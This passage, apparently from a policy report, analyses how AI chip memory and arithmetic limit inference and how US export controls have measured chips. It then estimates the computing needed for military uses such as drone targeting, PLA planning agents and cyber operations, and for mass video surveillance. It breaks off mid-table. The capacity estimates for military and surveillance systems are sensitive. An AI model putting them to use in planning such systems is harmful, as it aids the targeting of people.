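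In the second phase, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read the parameters and the conversation's whole cache again for every token, and it does only a little arithmetic with what it reads. Decode speed is therefore usually limited by memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip reads memory. According to Somala in *Ban the H20*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, chips typically use only about 10% of their peak arithmetic speed during decode, compared with 30 to 50% in training.

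A dense model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, can run on one H100. Reading a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^15 operations, which the chip could do in 0.7 seconds at its peak 8-bit speed. Writing an answer of 1,000 tokens takes a tenth as much arithmetic, or 0.07 seconds at the same speed. But the chip also has to read all 70 GB of parameters for each token, and at 3,350 GB per second, a thousand reads take 21 seconds.

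Because the two phases strain different parts of a chip, some companies run them on separate machines. *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*, by Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov, describes how the internet company Cloudflare does this. One server reads the prompt and builds the cache, and a second collects the cache and writes the answer. The two servers can use different kinds of chip, so a company with a few chips that are fast at arithmetic and many slower ones could keep the fast ones for prefill.

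Prefill also shrinks when a provider keeps old caches. An AI agent sends the model its entire history at every step, including instructions, earlier messages and tool outputs. If the provider still has the cache from the previous step, the model only has to process the new text.

### How many users change the answer

As on a PC, decode speed for a single user is limited to memory bandwidth divided by the bytes read for each token. The table gives this limit for the 70-billion-parameter model on four Nvidia chips, along with the shortest possible time for reading the 10,000-token prompt. The memory figures come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* and, for the H20, from Somala.

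| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Fastest decode, one user | Fastest prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 96 GB | 4,000 GB per second | 57 tokens per second | 4.7 seconds |
| H100 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB per second | 48 tokens per second | 0.7 seconds |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB per second | 69 tokens per second | 0.7 seconds |
| B200 | 180 GB | 8,000 GB per second | 114 tokens per second | 0.3 seconds |

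A provider with many users can do much better than this in total, because it spreads each read of the parameters over a whole batch of requests. The time needed to write one token for everyone is then whichever of these is longer:

- bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth
- operations per user × number of users ÷ arithmetic speed

With a few users, the first is longer, and adding another user costs almost nothing. Beyond a certain number, the second is longer, and arithmetic becomes the limit. For this model the change comes at about 37 users on an H20 and 295 on an H100. Ignoring the caches for the moment, the total output is at most:

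| Users at once | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 tokens per second | 48 |
| 32 | 1,800 | 1,500 |
| 256 | 2,100 | 12,300 |

Arithmetic speed matters a great deal for a chatbot with many users and short conversations, so a limit on it restricts running the chatbot at scale.

Long conversations change the result again, because all users share the model's parameters but each needs a separate cache. Suppose each cache takes up 5 GB, and the provider spreads the same model over a server with eight chips. Eight H100s have room for 114 users and could generate about 4,800 tokens per second in total. Eight H20s have room for 139 users and could generate about 5,800. The H20s are ahead again, by about a fifth, even though their processors are far slower.

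Model design also affects whether arithmetic or memory is the limit. Somala points out that DeepSeek found a way to shrink the cache by more than 90%, which moves short and medium-length conversations back towards being limited by arithmetic. According to *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), how much arithmetic AI agents need relative to memory also depends on the task, the model and the software.

The H100 and H200 offer a cleaner comparison because they have the same processor and therefore the same total processing performance (TPP), the arithmetic score used in export controls. The H200 differs only in having more and faster memory. According to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article by the investment firm Wing VC, the H200 can produce up to 1.9 times as much output as the H100 when running a 70-billion-parameter model. Its memory bandwidth is only 1.4 times as high, and the extra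 memory probably explains much of the remaining gain. With 70 GB of parameters loaded, an H100 has 10 GB left for caches and an H200 has 71 GB, so the H200 can serve bigger batches.

### What US limits have counted

| Date | What the limit counted | Chip that shows its effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Arithmetic speed and interconnect speed, both above a limit | H800, allowed |
| October 2023 | TPP, and TPP per unit of chip area | H800, blocked; H20, allowed |
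| April 2025 | Memory and interconnect bandwidth, by a notice to Nvidia | H20, licence required |
| January 2026 | TPP and memory bandwidth, as conditions for considering a licence | H200, eligible |

The first limits, in October 2022, applied only to chips that exceeded both an arithmetic score of 4,800, calculated in the same way as TPP, and a speed of 600 GB per second for connections to other chips. The connection threshold made sense for training, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results. But a chip had to get below only one threshold to avoid the limits, so Nvidia slowed the H100's connections, left its arithmetic speed unchanged, and sold the result to China as the H800. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, says the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the US blocked it, and that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s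 and H20s.

In October 2023, BIS removed the interconnect condition. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slow its connections. BIS also introduced a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The density thresholds were meant to stop makers from selling small, efficient chips that each scored below the TPP limit but that a buyer could combine. The rules covered data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Neither TPP nor density accounted for memory.

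### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. The chip performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below 2,400. Its density is about 2.9, just below 3.2. But its memory is larger and faster than the H100's.

Somala reports that when serving small batches, the H20's peak output was 20% higher than the H100's, and its delay between tokens was 25% shorter. The 20% closely matches the difference in memory bandwidth, so it applies to decode when memory bandwidth is the limit. The H20 takes nearly seven times as long as the H100 for prefill, and it is much slower with large batches of short conversations. The Institute for Progress's claim that the H20 is 20% faster "for inference tasks" is therefore too broad.

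Even so, a limit on arithmetic speed was a poor measure of what the H20 could do. In early 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million of them for more than $16 billion. The order was equivalent to about 195,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, but to about 1.55 million in memory bandwidth, about eight times as many. Which count is right for a buyer depends on what the chips are for.

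The Institute for Progress argued that the order mattered for developing models too. Developers use inference to generate synthetic training data, and reinforcement learning requires a model to write huge numbers of attempts to be scored. The H20 was well suited to this inference, though it wasn't particularly fast at training.

Another rule already barred Chinese buyers from using the chips in a "supercomputer", which by the institute's calculation meant any site with more than about 2,700 H20s. To comply, the three companies would have had to spread the order over around 500 data centres. The institute considered this very unlikely, since large sites are more efficient, and thought Tencent had probably broken the rule before.

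The controls also treated memory inconsistently. BIS already required a licence for high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips use, when a company sold it separately, but not when it came attached to an H20. The institute suggested either extending the existing memory rule to data-centre chips that contain such memory, or adding memory bandwidth as a third measure alongside TPP and performance density. It noted that the first option would be simpler, while the second would let BIS set and update its own limit.

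In April 2025, shortly after the institute published its proposal, Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. The government cited the risk that buyers would use the H20 in supercomputers. In July it said it would grant licences, but it kept bandwidth as a criterion for which chips needed one.

### The H200 and a limit on memory

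In January 2026, BIS set terms for the H200 that used both kinds of measure. It would reportedly consider licences for China case by case if a chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The H200 meets both conditions, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 GB per second. The newer B200 meets neither, with 36,000 and 8,000.

TPP alone would separate these two chips, but the memory condition matters for future chips. Without it, Nvidia could make another chip like the H20 by attaching the B200's memory to a slower processor.

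A limit on memory bandwidth also has gaps, because it is based on the assumption that a chip keeps the model in separate memory and that reading this memory is the bottleneck. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* notes that this is reasonable for graphics processors like Nvidia's, but other designs move data differently. A chip that holds parameters in memory on the processor itself could generate text quickly with very little of the bandwidth that the limit counts. Counting operations has a similar problem, since an operation on one design can do more useful work than on another.

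The H200 terms have hardly been tested. China has effectively blocked imports of the chip to encourage companies to buy domestic ones, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. In November 2026, BIS also introduced a rule on rented chips. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, it requires a licence to supply overseas data centres that give Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute.

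### An index of inference performance

In November 2026, Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, which measures chips' performance at running models instead of training them (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once while running AI agents, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com.

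The index assumes a particular workload, in which each request has 262,000 tokens of history already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. This resembles a long coding session. Li then models how a chip would handle it from five properties:

- arithmetic speed
- amount of memory
- memory bandwidth
- speed of the connections between chips
- ability to calculate with shorter, less precise numbers

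On this index, one GB300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, equals eight H200s. By peak 8-bit arithmetic, it equals only about two and a half.

Epoch AI also combined the index with data on chip sales to estimate that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while peak 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. A regulator who counted only arithmetic would have underestimated the growth in capacity. Capacity grew faster because of Blackwell chips, which by mid-2026 made up 50% of the world's peak arithmetic but 73% of its capacity to run agents. Per unit of peak arithmetic, they provided about 2.7 times as much capacity as the other chips did on average.

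The gap between the two growth rates should narrow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the growth in the total stock. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, also brings a smaller gain on the index, about 2.2-fold per chip.

These results contradict an argument common in early 2025. Somala reasoned that arithmetic speed had been growing threefold every two years and memory bandwidth only 1.6-fold, so newer chips would gain little at inference. On that basis, a chip one generation old might deliver 60 to 70% of the newest chip's inference performance. On Epoch AI's index, the H200 delivers about 12% of the GB300's performance. Older chips remain useful, but on long agent tasks they have fallen much further behind than the trend in memory bandwidth implied.

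### Checking the index against real machines

The index is calculated from chip specifications and leaves out software maturity and how efficiently a particular model runs. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, Moonshot's large open-weight model, a GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output. Software is often much better for one chip than for another, so the shortfall can vary and make comparisons between chips unreliable. Wing VC cites a case in which software alone made a 19-fold difference on equivalent processors.

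Measured gaps between the GB300 and the H200 are much larger than eightfold. Artificial Analysis's AA-AgentPerf test replays recorded coding-agent sessions to measure how many agents a system can run at once while responding quickly enough. In Nvidia's first results, using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a GB300 supported 57.5 agents and an H200 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. That is a 41-fold difference per chip, or 20-fold for the same electrical power.

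NVIDIA also reports that in a similar test from SemiAnalysis, GB300 systems produced up to 15 times as much output as H200 systems for the same power when running DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much when running Kimi K3.

The size of the models probably explains the difference between 15 and 80. Kimi K3 takes up about 1,400 GB even when compressed, according to Bloomberg's *Kimi K3's huge size keeps demand strong for AI memory and processors*. A standard server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB of memory, so the model has to be split between servers, which communicate more slowly than chips in the same server. DeepSeek V4 Pro needs about 800 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on one server, though with limited room for caches. Either model fits easily on a GB300 system, which closely links 72 chips.

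Nvidia reports that Vera Rubin produces up to 30 times as much output as the GB300 for the same power, when each user gets 160 tokens per second. Nvidia has an interest in choosing tests that favour its newest products, and "up to" means the figure comes from the most favourable setting. The GB300 may perform poorly at such a high speed, and the gap could be much smaller at lower speeds. Epoch AI's figure of 2.2 per chip is probably closer to the typical improvement, although it measures something slightly different.

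Estimates of how many H200s equal one GB300 range from 2.5 by arithmetic to 8 by Epoch AI's index and 41 or more in some tests. To make this conversion, an official would first have to decide which model the chips will run, how long the conversations will be and how quickly users expect an answer.

### Huawei's Ascend 950DT

In December 2026, two Chinese developers reported results on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, a chip with much slower arithmetic than Nvidia's but fairly fast memory. It performs 1,034 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid used figures from DeepSeek to compare it with Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell chip slightly older than the GB300.

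| | Ascend 950DT | Blackwell | Ascend as a share of Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic | 1,034 trillion operations per second | Not given | 17% |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,000 GB per second | 8,000 | 50% |
| Prefill | 26,030 tokens per second | 77,740 | 33% |
| Decode, at the same speed per user | About 6,800 tokens per second | Not given | About 30% |
| Off-peak revenue per chip | About €15 an hour | About €41 | 37% |

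The 17% may be slightly low, since SemiAnalysis' specifications for the closely related B200 imply about 23%. With either figure, the Ascend chip runs DeepSeek's models better than its arithmetic speed suggests, but worse than its memory bandwidth suggests. Decode falls short of the 50% that bandwidth alone would predict, perhaps because the chip was serving many users at once, and larger batches need more arithmetic and communication. Each user received 212 tokens per second, so the chip's total of 6,800 tokens per second implies about 32 users.

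DeepSeek had recently raised the same chip's decode output from 2,469 tokens per second to about 6,800, a factor of 2.75, by changing the software. Its V4.1 Flash model is a mixture of experts, and DeepSeek spread those experts over 64 chips instead of 32. Each chip then has fewer parameters to store and read, but the chips must exchange data more often, which Huawei's fast connections allow. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had estimated as a rule of thumb that one Blackwell chip was worth four Ascends, while the 30% figure implies a little over three. The chip's TPP and memory bandwidth stayed the same, so no limit based on specifications could have reflected the change.

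MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported an even closer result for its M4 model. According to its technical report, as quoted by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, an Ascend 950DT generated 1,589 tokens per second in total while each user received 100 per second. MiniMax says this speed matched that of smaller models on the GB300 and beat every GB200 result in its comparison. The Ascend chip has half the GB300's memory and bandwidth, and 13% of its peak 4-bit arithmetic speed.

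A rough calculation shows how that is possible. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters but uses 66 billion for each token, so writing 1,589 tokens takes about 2.1 × 10^14 operations. That is only a fifth of the operations the Ascend chip can perform in a second at 8 bits. Faster arithmetic would therefore have helped little unless memory and communication had also improved.

These results come from the developers, who have reasons to present Chinese chips favourably. MiniMax compared different models on different chips, so part of its advantage may come from M4's design, and Blackwell chips might run M4 faster still. DeepSeek published the core of its software but withheld two important parts, the schedulers that divide prefill from decode and the system that stores caches. It reports a cache hit rate of 97.2%. If that rate applies to tokens, the chips have to process only about 3 of every 100 tokens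 users send, so their slow prefill matters much less. Another company with the same chips but without that caching system might get considerably worse performance.

The results also don't carry over to pre-training, which depends mainly on arithmetic, so better memory management can't make up for a lack of computing power. TecnoAndroid reports that DeepSeek still trains its models on Nvidia chips and moves inference to Huawei's. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, since a company could generate the model's attempts on chips like the Ascend 950DT and update the parameters on Nvidia chips.

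## How much computing do military uses of AI need?

Military AI can need anything from a $249 module that recognises targets on board a drone to the many thousands of advanced chips it takes to develop a frontier model. A headquarters can run capable language models for planning, intelligence and logistics on a few servers. Limits on chip performance hardly affect the smallest of these uses, but they have more effect on developing new models and on armed forces that want to run the newest ones for thousands of people at once.

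### The military case for chip controls

BIS gave military reasons when it first restricted advanced chips in October 2022. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), China was using advanced computing to:

- design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and analyse their effects on the battlefield;
- improve autonomous systems, such as those for electronic warfare, radar and jamming;
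- make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate.

BIS also wanted to hinder intelligence analysis and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. Some of its existing controls depended on suppliers knowing how a buyer would use a product. BIS argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made these controls less effective, because suppliers could no longer easily tell which products were for military use.

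The reasoning later shifted towards AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added that models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons. It also extended the controls to Chinese companies' data centres abroad, to stop those companies from training models there. In January 2025, the bureau restricted exports of the parameters of certain advanced closed models, but the Trump administration soon abandoned the rule.

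This later reasoning focused on developing models, but most of the activities on the 2022 list involve running finished models or conventional simulations, and some need very little hardware.

### Target recognition on drones and missiles

Ukrainian military intelligence has repeatedly found Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer made for robots and cameras, in Russian weapons. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* describes one in the V2U, an attack drone that reportedly uses image recognition to identify and select its own targets. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports another, alongside an infrared camera, in a Shahed-136 that Ukrainian forces shot down in June 2025. In August 2026, ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* reported one in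 the S-71 cruise missile.

HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* identifies the missile's module as an Orin NX with 16 GB of memory. The table compares its TPP with those of other Orin modules and with 4,800, the TPP at which any chip needs a licence. The scores are NVIDIA's advertised peak speeds multiplied by 8 bits, so the official scores could be lower.

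| Hardware | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP, at most | Share of the 4,800 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano Super | 67 | 536 | 11% |
| Orin NX, 16 GB | 157 | 1,256 | 26% |
| AGX Orin, 64 GB | 275 | 2,200 | 46% |
| H100, for comparison | 1,979 | 15,800 | 330% |

Recognising objects in a video takes little arithmetic compared with running a language model. If a recognition model needs 100 billion operations per image and the camera takes 30 images per second, the model needs 3 trillion operations per second, or about 2% of the Orin NX's peak. Drone designers must also consider weight, heat and batteries. An Orin NX is smaller than a credit card and draws 10 to 40 watts, while an H100 can draw 700.

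Onboard recognition is also cheap to run at scale, because each drone carries its own computer. TechSpot reports a price of $249 for the 67-trillion-operation version, so modules for 10,000 drones would cost about $2.5 million.

It is less clear how well the software works. Ukrainian intelligence, which has an interest in showing that sanctions need tightening, says only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI in the S-71. HotHardware reports that analysts think the module processes camera images and adjusts the missile's course as it approaches the target. The evidence for the V2U is more specific but doesn't include a success rate.

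A lower chip threshold would be a poor remedy. To cover the cheapest module, BIS would have to cut the limit from 4,800 to about 500, a limit that would also cover ordinary gaming cards. Russia is already under separate trade restrictions, and Nvidia doesn't sell Jetsons there. Yet the markings on the S-71's processor date its packaging to October 2025, long after those restrictions began. Nvidia says resellers offer many used modules and that it can't track them.

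Large language models are much harder to put on a drone. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* cites experts at a Chinese army academy who think DeepSeek's R1 is too big for small autonomous platforms. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 340 GB at 4 bits each, or 21 times the memory of the module in the missile. The experts thought DeepSeek-V3 was more suitable, but it has the same number of parameters. A drone would have to carry a much smaller model or connect to a large one by radio, which an enemy might jam.

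### What the Chinese military has tried to buy

Most public evidence about military language models comes from China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), which advertises many of its purchases online. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers, who work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used a language model to translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves.

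PLA units wanted software to predict social unrest and political tensions from news and social media, combine data from different sensors, and suggest targets. One unit asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems.

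Many later requests mention DeepSeek's models. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe an August 2025 request for a system to translate documents, extract information, write reports and analyse flight paths. Another unit wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. The Jamestown Foundation counted dozens of notices naming DeepSeek over about six months of 2025.

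The news agency Reuters reached a lower count, with about a dozen tenders naming DeepSeek, according to Taiwan News. The Reuters investigation, which TechCentral reprinted as *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025), draws on hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. Both counts are tiny compared with the 25,000 notices that appear on the PLA's procurement platform each day. But DeepSeek's models are free to download, so a unit that already has suitable computers can use one without publishing a tender.

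The largest review of hardware is WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them listed a specific chip. The A100 appeared in 177 records, the A800 (a version of the A100 with slower connections, made for China) in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17.

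The quantities are mostly small. The table gives examples from WireScreen, from McFaul and Bresnick, and from The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026).

| Date | Purpose | Hardware requested or contracted |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Password cracking | Four servers with A100s |
| July 2024 | Not stated | 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, with access to V100s or A100s |
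| May 2025 | Electromagnetic and infrared modelling with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B | 16 H100s |
| July 2025 | Simulating a "demonstration and verification system" | A server with H20s |
| 2019–2025 | Computing cluster for the National University of Defense Technology | 474 nodes, for about $55 million |

These records show what military units wanted and sometimes which supplier won the contract, but not what was delivered. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* notes that the records don't indicate whether controlled chips reached the military, although WireScreen's title says that the PLA "has been acquiring" them. Some tenders failed, and units had to advertise them again. Probasco and colleagues also don't know whether the projects they studied produced anything that worked. The records exclude classified purchases, which probably include the most important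 systems.

The records may also understate the PLA's computing power, because the PLA buys Chinese hardware too. The Jamestown Foundation found that 100 Trust, a private company with one of the largest DeepSeek-related contracts, builds its systems mainly on Huawei processors, which a count of Nvidia chips would not include.

### How many planning agents could sixteen chips run?

The May 2025 request gives a realistic size for a small military cluster. Suppose the laboratory had bought sixteen H20s instead of H100s. The H20 falls just below the arithmetic limits, although it has needed a licence since April 2025 because of its memory. How many agents could this cluster run if each read incoming reports and wrote assessments for a commander?

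The estimate assumes two servers of eight chips, each running its own copy of the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at 8 bits per parameter. It also assumes that:

- each agent keeps about 15,000 tokens of orders, reports and earlier work in its cache, which takes up 5 GB;
- in each round, every agent reads 5,000 new tokens and writes an assessment of 2,000 tokens, or about three pages;
- the chips reach half of their peak memory bandwidth and half of their peak arithmetic speed.

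Memory determines the number of agents. A server has 768 GB, and the model takes up 70 GB:

(768 − 70) ÷ 5 ≈ 139 agents per server, or 278 in all

A server has to read the parameters and all the caches, 765 GB in total, to write one token for every agent. At half of its combined bandwidth of 32,000 GB per second, this takes 0.048 seconds, so writing the assessments takes 96 seconds. Reading the new reports requires about 9.7 × 10^16 operations and takes another 82 seconds. Each of the 278 agents could therefore finish an assessment every three minutes.

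The same method gives results for two other chips, the H100 and the older V100 with 32 GB of memory.

| Sixteen chips | TPP per chip | Agents at once | Time per round | Assessments per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | 74 | 3.2 minutes | 1,400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 278 | 3.0 minutes | 5,600 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 228 | 1.8 minutes | 7,800 |

The H100s have nearly seven times the arithmetic speed of the H20s but produce only about 40% more assessments, because the agents spend much of their time waiting for memory. Even the V100s could support a small headquarters. A limit on arithmetic speed would therefore not stop an armed force from running a language model of this size for dozens or hundreds of staff.

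The number of agents the H20 cluster can run depends heavily on how much history each one keeps in memory. With 100,000 tokens of history per agent instead of 15,000, it could run only about 42 agents. A bigger model reduces the number further. Kimi K3 takes up about 1,400 GB, so it would need both servers and leave room for 27 agents with 5 GB caches.

Assessments produced every three minutes may also be poor. The 70-billion-parameter model is far less capable than the newest ones, and its errors would accumulate over a long planning task. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese military researchers have reported that DeepSeek-V3 sometimes gives unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. They also criticised tests whose samples were too small to support firm conclusions.

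Claims of very fast planning need particular care. According to The Decoder, Chinese researchers said that a system using DeepSeek could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, or about 208 per second. Sixteen H20s running the 70-billion-parameter model could generate at most 11,600 tokens per second, or 56 tokens per scenario. Unless the researchers had a much larger cluster or a much smaller model, conventional simulation software probably did most of the assessment.

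### Cyber operations

A military that relies on open-weight models can have cyber capabilities roughly half a year behind those of the best closed models, judging by the lags that Epoch AI and the UK's AI Security Institute measured in 2026.

GLM-5.2, one of the models the institute tested, fits on a single server with eight H20s when stored at 4 bits per parameter. More servers would let a military unit examine more software at once or make more attempts at a difficult task. Chip limits can therefore restrict the scale of cyber operations without preventing them.

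How much a six-month lag matters depends on the defender. Defenders who have newer models and act on what they find can fix many weaknesses before an attacker's model can discover them. An organisation that takes a year to install fixes gains much less from that head start.

The PLA is clearly interested in this use. According to McFaul and Bresnick, a unit in Anhui Province asked in March 2025 for a cyber training range that would work with DeepSeek and support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In WireScreen's records, the Cyberspace Force, which is responsible for cyberwarfare, was the largest buyer of American AI hardware among the military's branches.

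Some of these purchases may have little to do with AI. The four A100 servers in the table had to support hashcat, a program that guesses passwords. WireScreen's analyst, John Costello, told The New York Times that the unit might also train an AI system for hacking, but password cracking is the only use listed in the request. Cracking passwords takes huge numbers of independent guesses, so a unit could also do it with a larger number of slower chips.

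### Simulating weapons and training models

Weapons design can use far more computing than a planning system, but little is public about the machines involved. The 10 million core-hours requested in July 2024 equal about six weeks of work for 10,000 processor cores. According to The New York Times, the units seeking Nvidia chips included some that work on simulations of nuclear explosions. BIS has linked Chinese supercomputing centres to nuclear weapons work since 2015.

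TPP is a poor guide to how fast a chip can simulate explosions or airflow. These simulations often need 64-bit numbers, while AI models mostly use 16 bits or fewer. A chip designed for AI can have a high TPP and still be slow at 64-bit arithmetic.

Armed forces can adapt an existing language model with very little hardware. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens of military text takes about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would finish in about 18 hours and sixteen H20s in five days, if they ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. The same H100s would need about 50 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Controls on chips' arithmetic speed therefore barely delay adaptation, but they can make training a frontier model from scratch impractical.

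Universities with military ties also work at this smaller scale. *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* (Thubron) describes a Bloomberg review of more than 25 Chinese universities and laboratories that collaborate with the military or defence industry and use or want older Nvidia chips. Many of the records concern a single eight-chip server or rented computing. Analysts warned that this is enough to adapt open-weight models for military research.

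The 474-node cluster is much larger. If each node had eight A100s, the university would have 3,792 chips. In *DeepSeek*, testimony to the US Congress, Allen (2025) says the final pre-training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. The A100 has about a third of the H800's arithmetic speed, so the cluster would need at least three months to repeat that run. But the nodes cost only about $116,000 each, so they may have held fewer chips.

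The final training run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. Allen points out that DeepSeek's figure leaves out hundreds of earlier experiments and all later training. He cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that the company had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. No military cluster in the public records is close to that size. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that commercial laboratories develop China's best models and that the PLA then adopts them.

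### Do armed forces need many advanced chips?

Nvidia argues that the PLA doesn't depend on its products. A spokesman told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the military has requested. The spokesman also said that China has enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare".

China's chip supply supports part of this argument. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, cites reports that Huawei will make 750,000 of its newest AI chips this year. That would be enough for almost 47,000 sixteen-chip clusters, though civilian companies want those chips too. According to Bresnick, Huawei produces less than 1% as much computing capacity as its American competitors. China could therefore equip many headquarters with its own chips and still lack the hardware to match American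 companies in developing and running frontier models.

Better software can make up for some of the difference. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examines Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Tencent trained on H20 chips, which export controls allowed at the time. The model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 and other leading open models on several benchmarks. The paper concludes that software can defeat an export strategy based on hardware thresholds. Allen disagrees with the stronger claim that developers no longer need large numbers of advanced chips. The Tencent case is compatible with his view, since it shows that a company can use weaker chips, not that it can manage with few of them.

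The main argument for the controls is that a military advantage comes from scale, speed and access to the newest models. In the planning estimate, each of these raises the demand for chips. One agent for each of 100,000 officers would take about 5,800 H20s. Replacing the H20s with H100s would shorten each round from 3 minutes to 1.8, which might matter in air defence but hardly to a staff that takes hours to approve a plan. Running Kimi K3 instead of the 70-billion-parameter model would take about ten times as many chips for the same number of agents.

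Chip controls also affect the PLA indirectly, by slowing the companies whose models it uses. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* reports that a US congressional commission found that a significant gap in computing power remained in 2026 and attributed it mainly to export restrictions. Bresnick nevertheless describes the controls as a way to buy time. He says that language models, decision support and the combining of sensor data need advanced computing, but several uses of computer vision do not. The planning estimate suggests an exception for small language models, which can run on hardware below the arithmetic limits.

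The controls have also caused some direct delay. Costello estimates that the PLA took about a year to adapt to them, by lowering its technical requirements, buying through shell companies and renting computing power. In one case, its logistics force signed a contract worth about $2.8 million for time on a commercial provider's chips. Customs officers can't stop rentals inside China, because no chips are shipped to the military.

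How much these delays matter depends on how quickly armed forces adopt new models. The best Chinese open-weight model trails the best public closed model by only about three months. A military that can test and deploy a new model within weeks could use that lead, but one that takes two years would be using models older than those its rival can download for free.

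## How much computing does AI surveillance need?

Recognising faces and number plates takes so little computing that it can run on chips far too slow to need an export licence. A single server can run a language model that reads the posts of a targeted group or writes files on selected people. AI surveillance needs large numbers of advanced chips only when an authority wants a model to examine everything, and video takes by far the most computing. In a district with 290,000 cameras, a small model that checked each camera's feed every ten seconds would need about 600 H100s.

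### Where each task runs

A face-recognition model finds a face in an image and turns it into an embedding, a list of perhaps 512 numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same person. The model usually runs on a small chip inside the camera, or in a box that serves a group of cameras. If it needs 100 billion operations per image, as in the drone example, and processes ten images a second, a camera chip with a peak of 4 trillion 8-bit operations per second could run it easily. The chip's TPP would be 32, less than 1% of the 4,800 licensing limit. One AGX Orin module, at 30% of its peak, could serve about 80 such cameras.

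Searching stored video also takes little computing if the system saved embeddings when it first analysed the footage. If 290,000 cameras each saved one 512-byte embedding every ten seconds, a day's worth would take about 1.3 terabytes. A single solid-state drive could read that in three minutes.

However, embeddings support only certain comparisons. A vision-language model is more flexible because it turns an image into tokens and reads them together with a written question. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, the security expert Schneier (2026) says the interesting new development is being able to question footage in ordinary language. These models need much more computation. If a model has 8 billion parameters and each image becomes 1,000 tokens, one image takes 1.6 × 10^13 operations, 160 times as many as the recognition model needs. An investigator can keep the total manageable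 by narrowing the search first. For example, checking one hour of video from 100 cameras, at one frame every ten seconds, would take about 12 minutes on an H100 or 20 minutes on ten old V100s.

| Task | Where it runs | Hardware | Does the chip's performance trigger a licence? |
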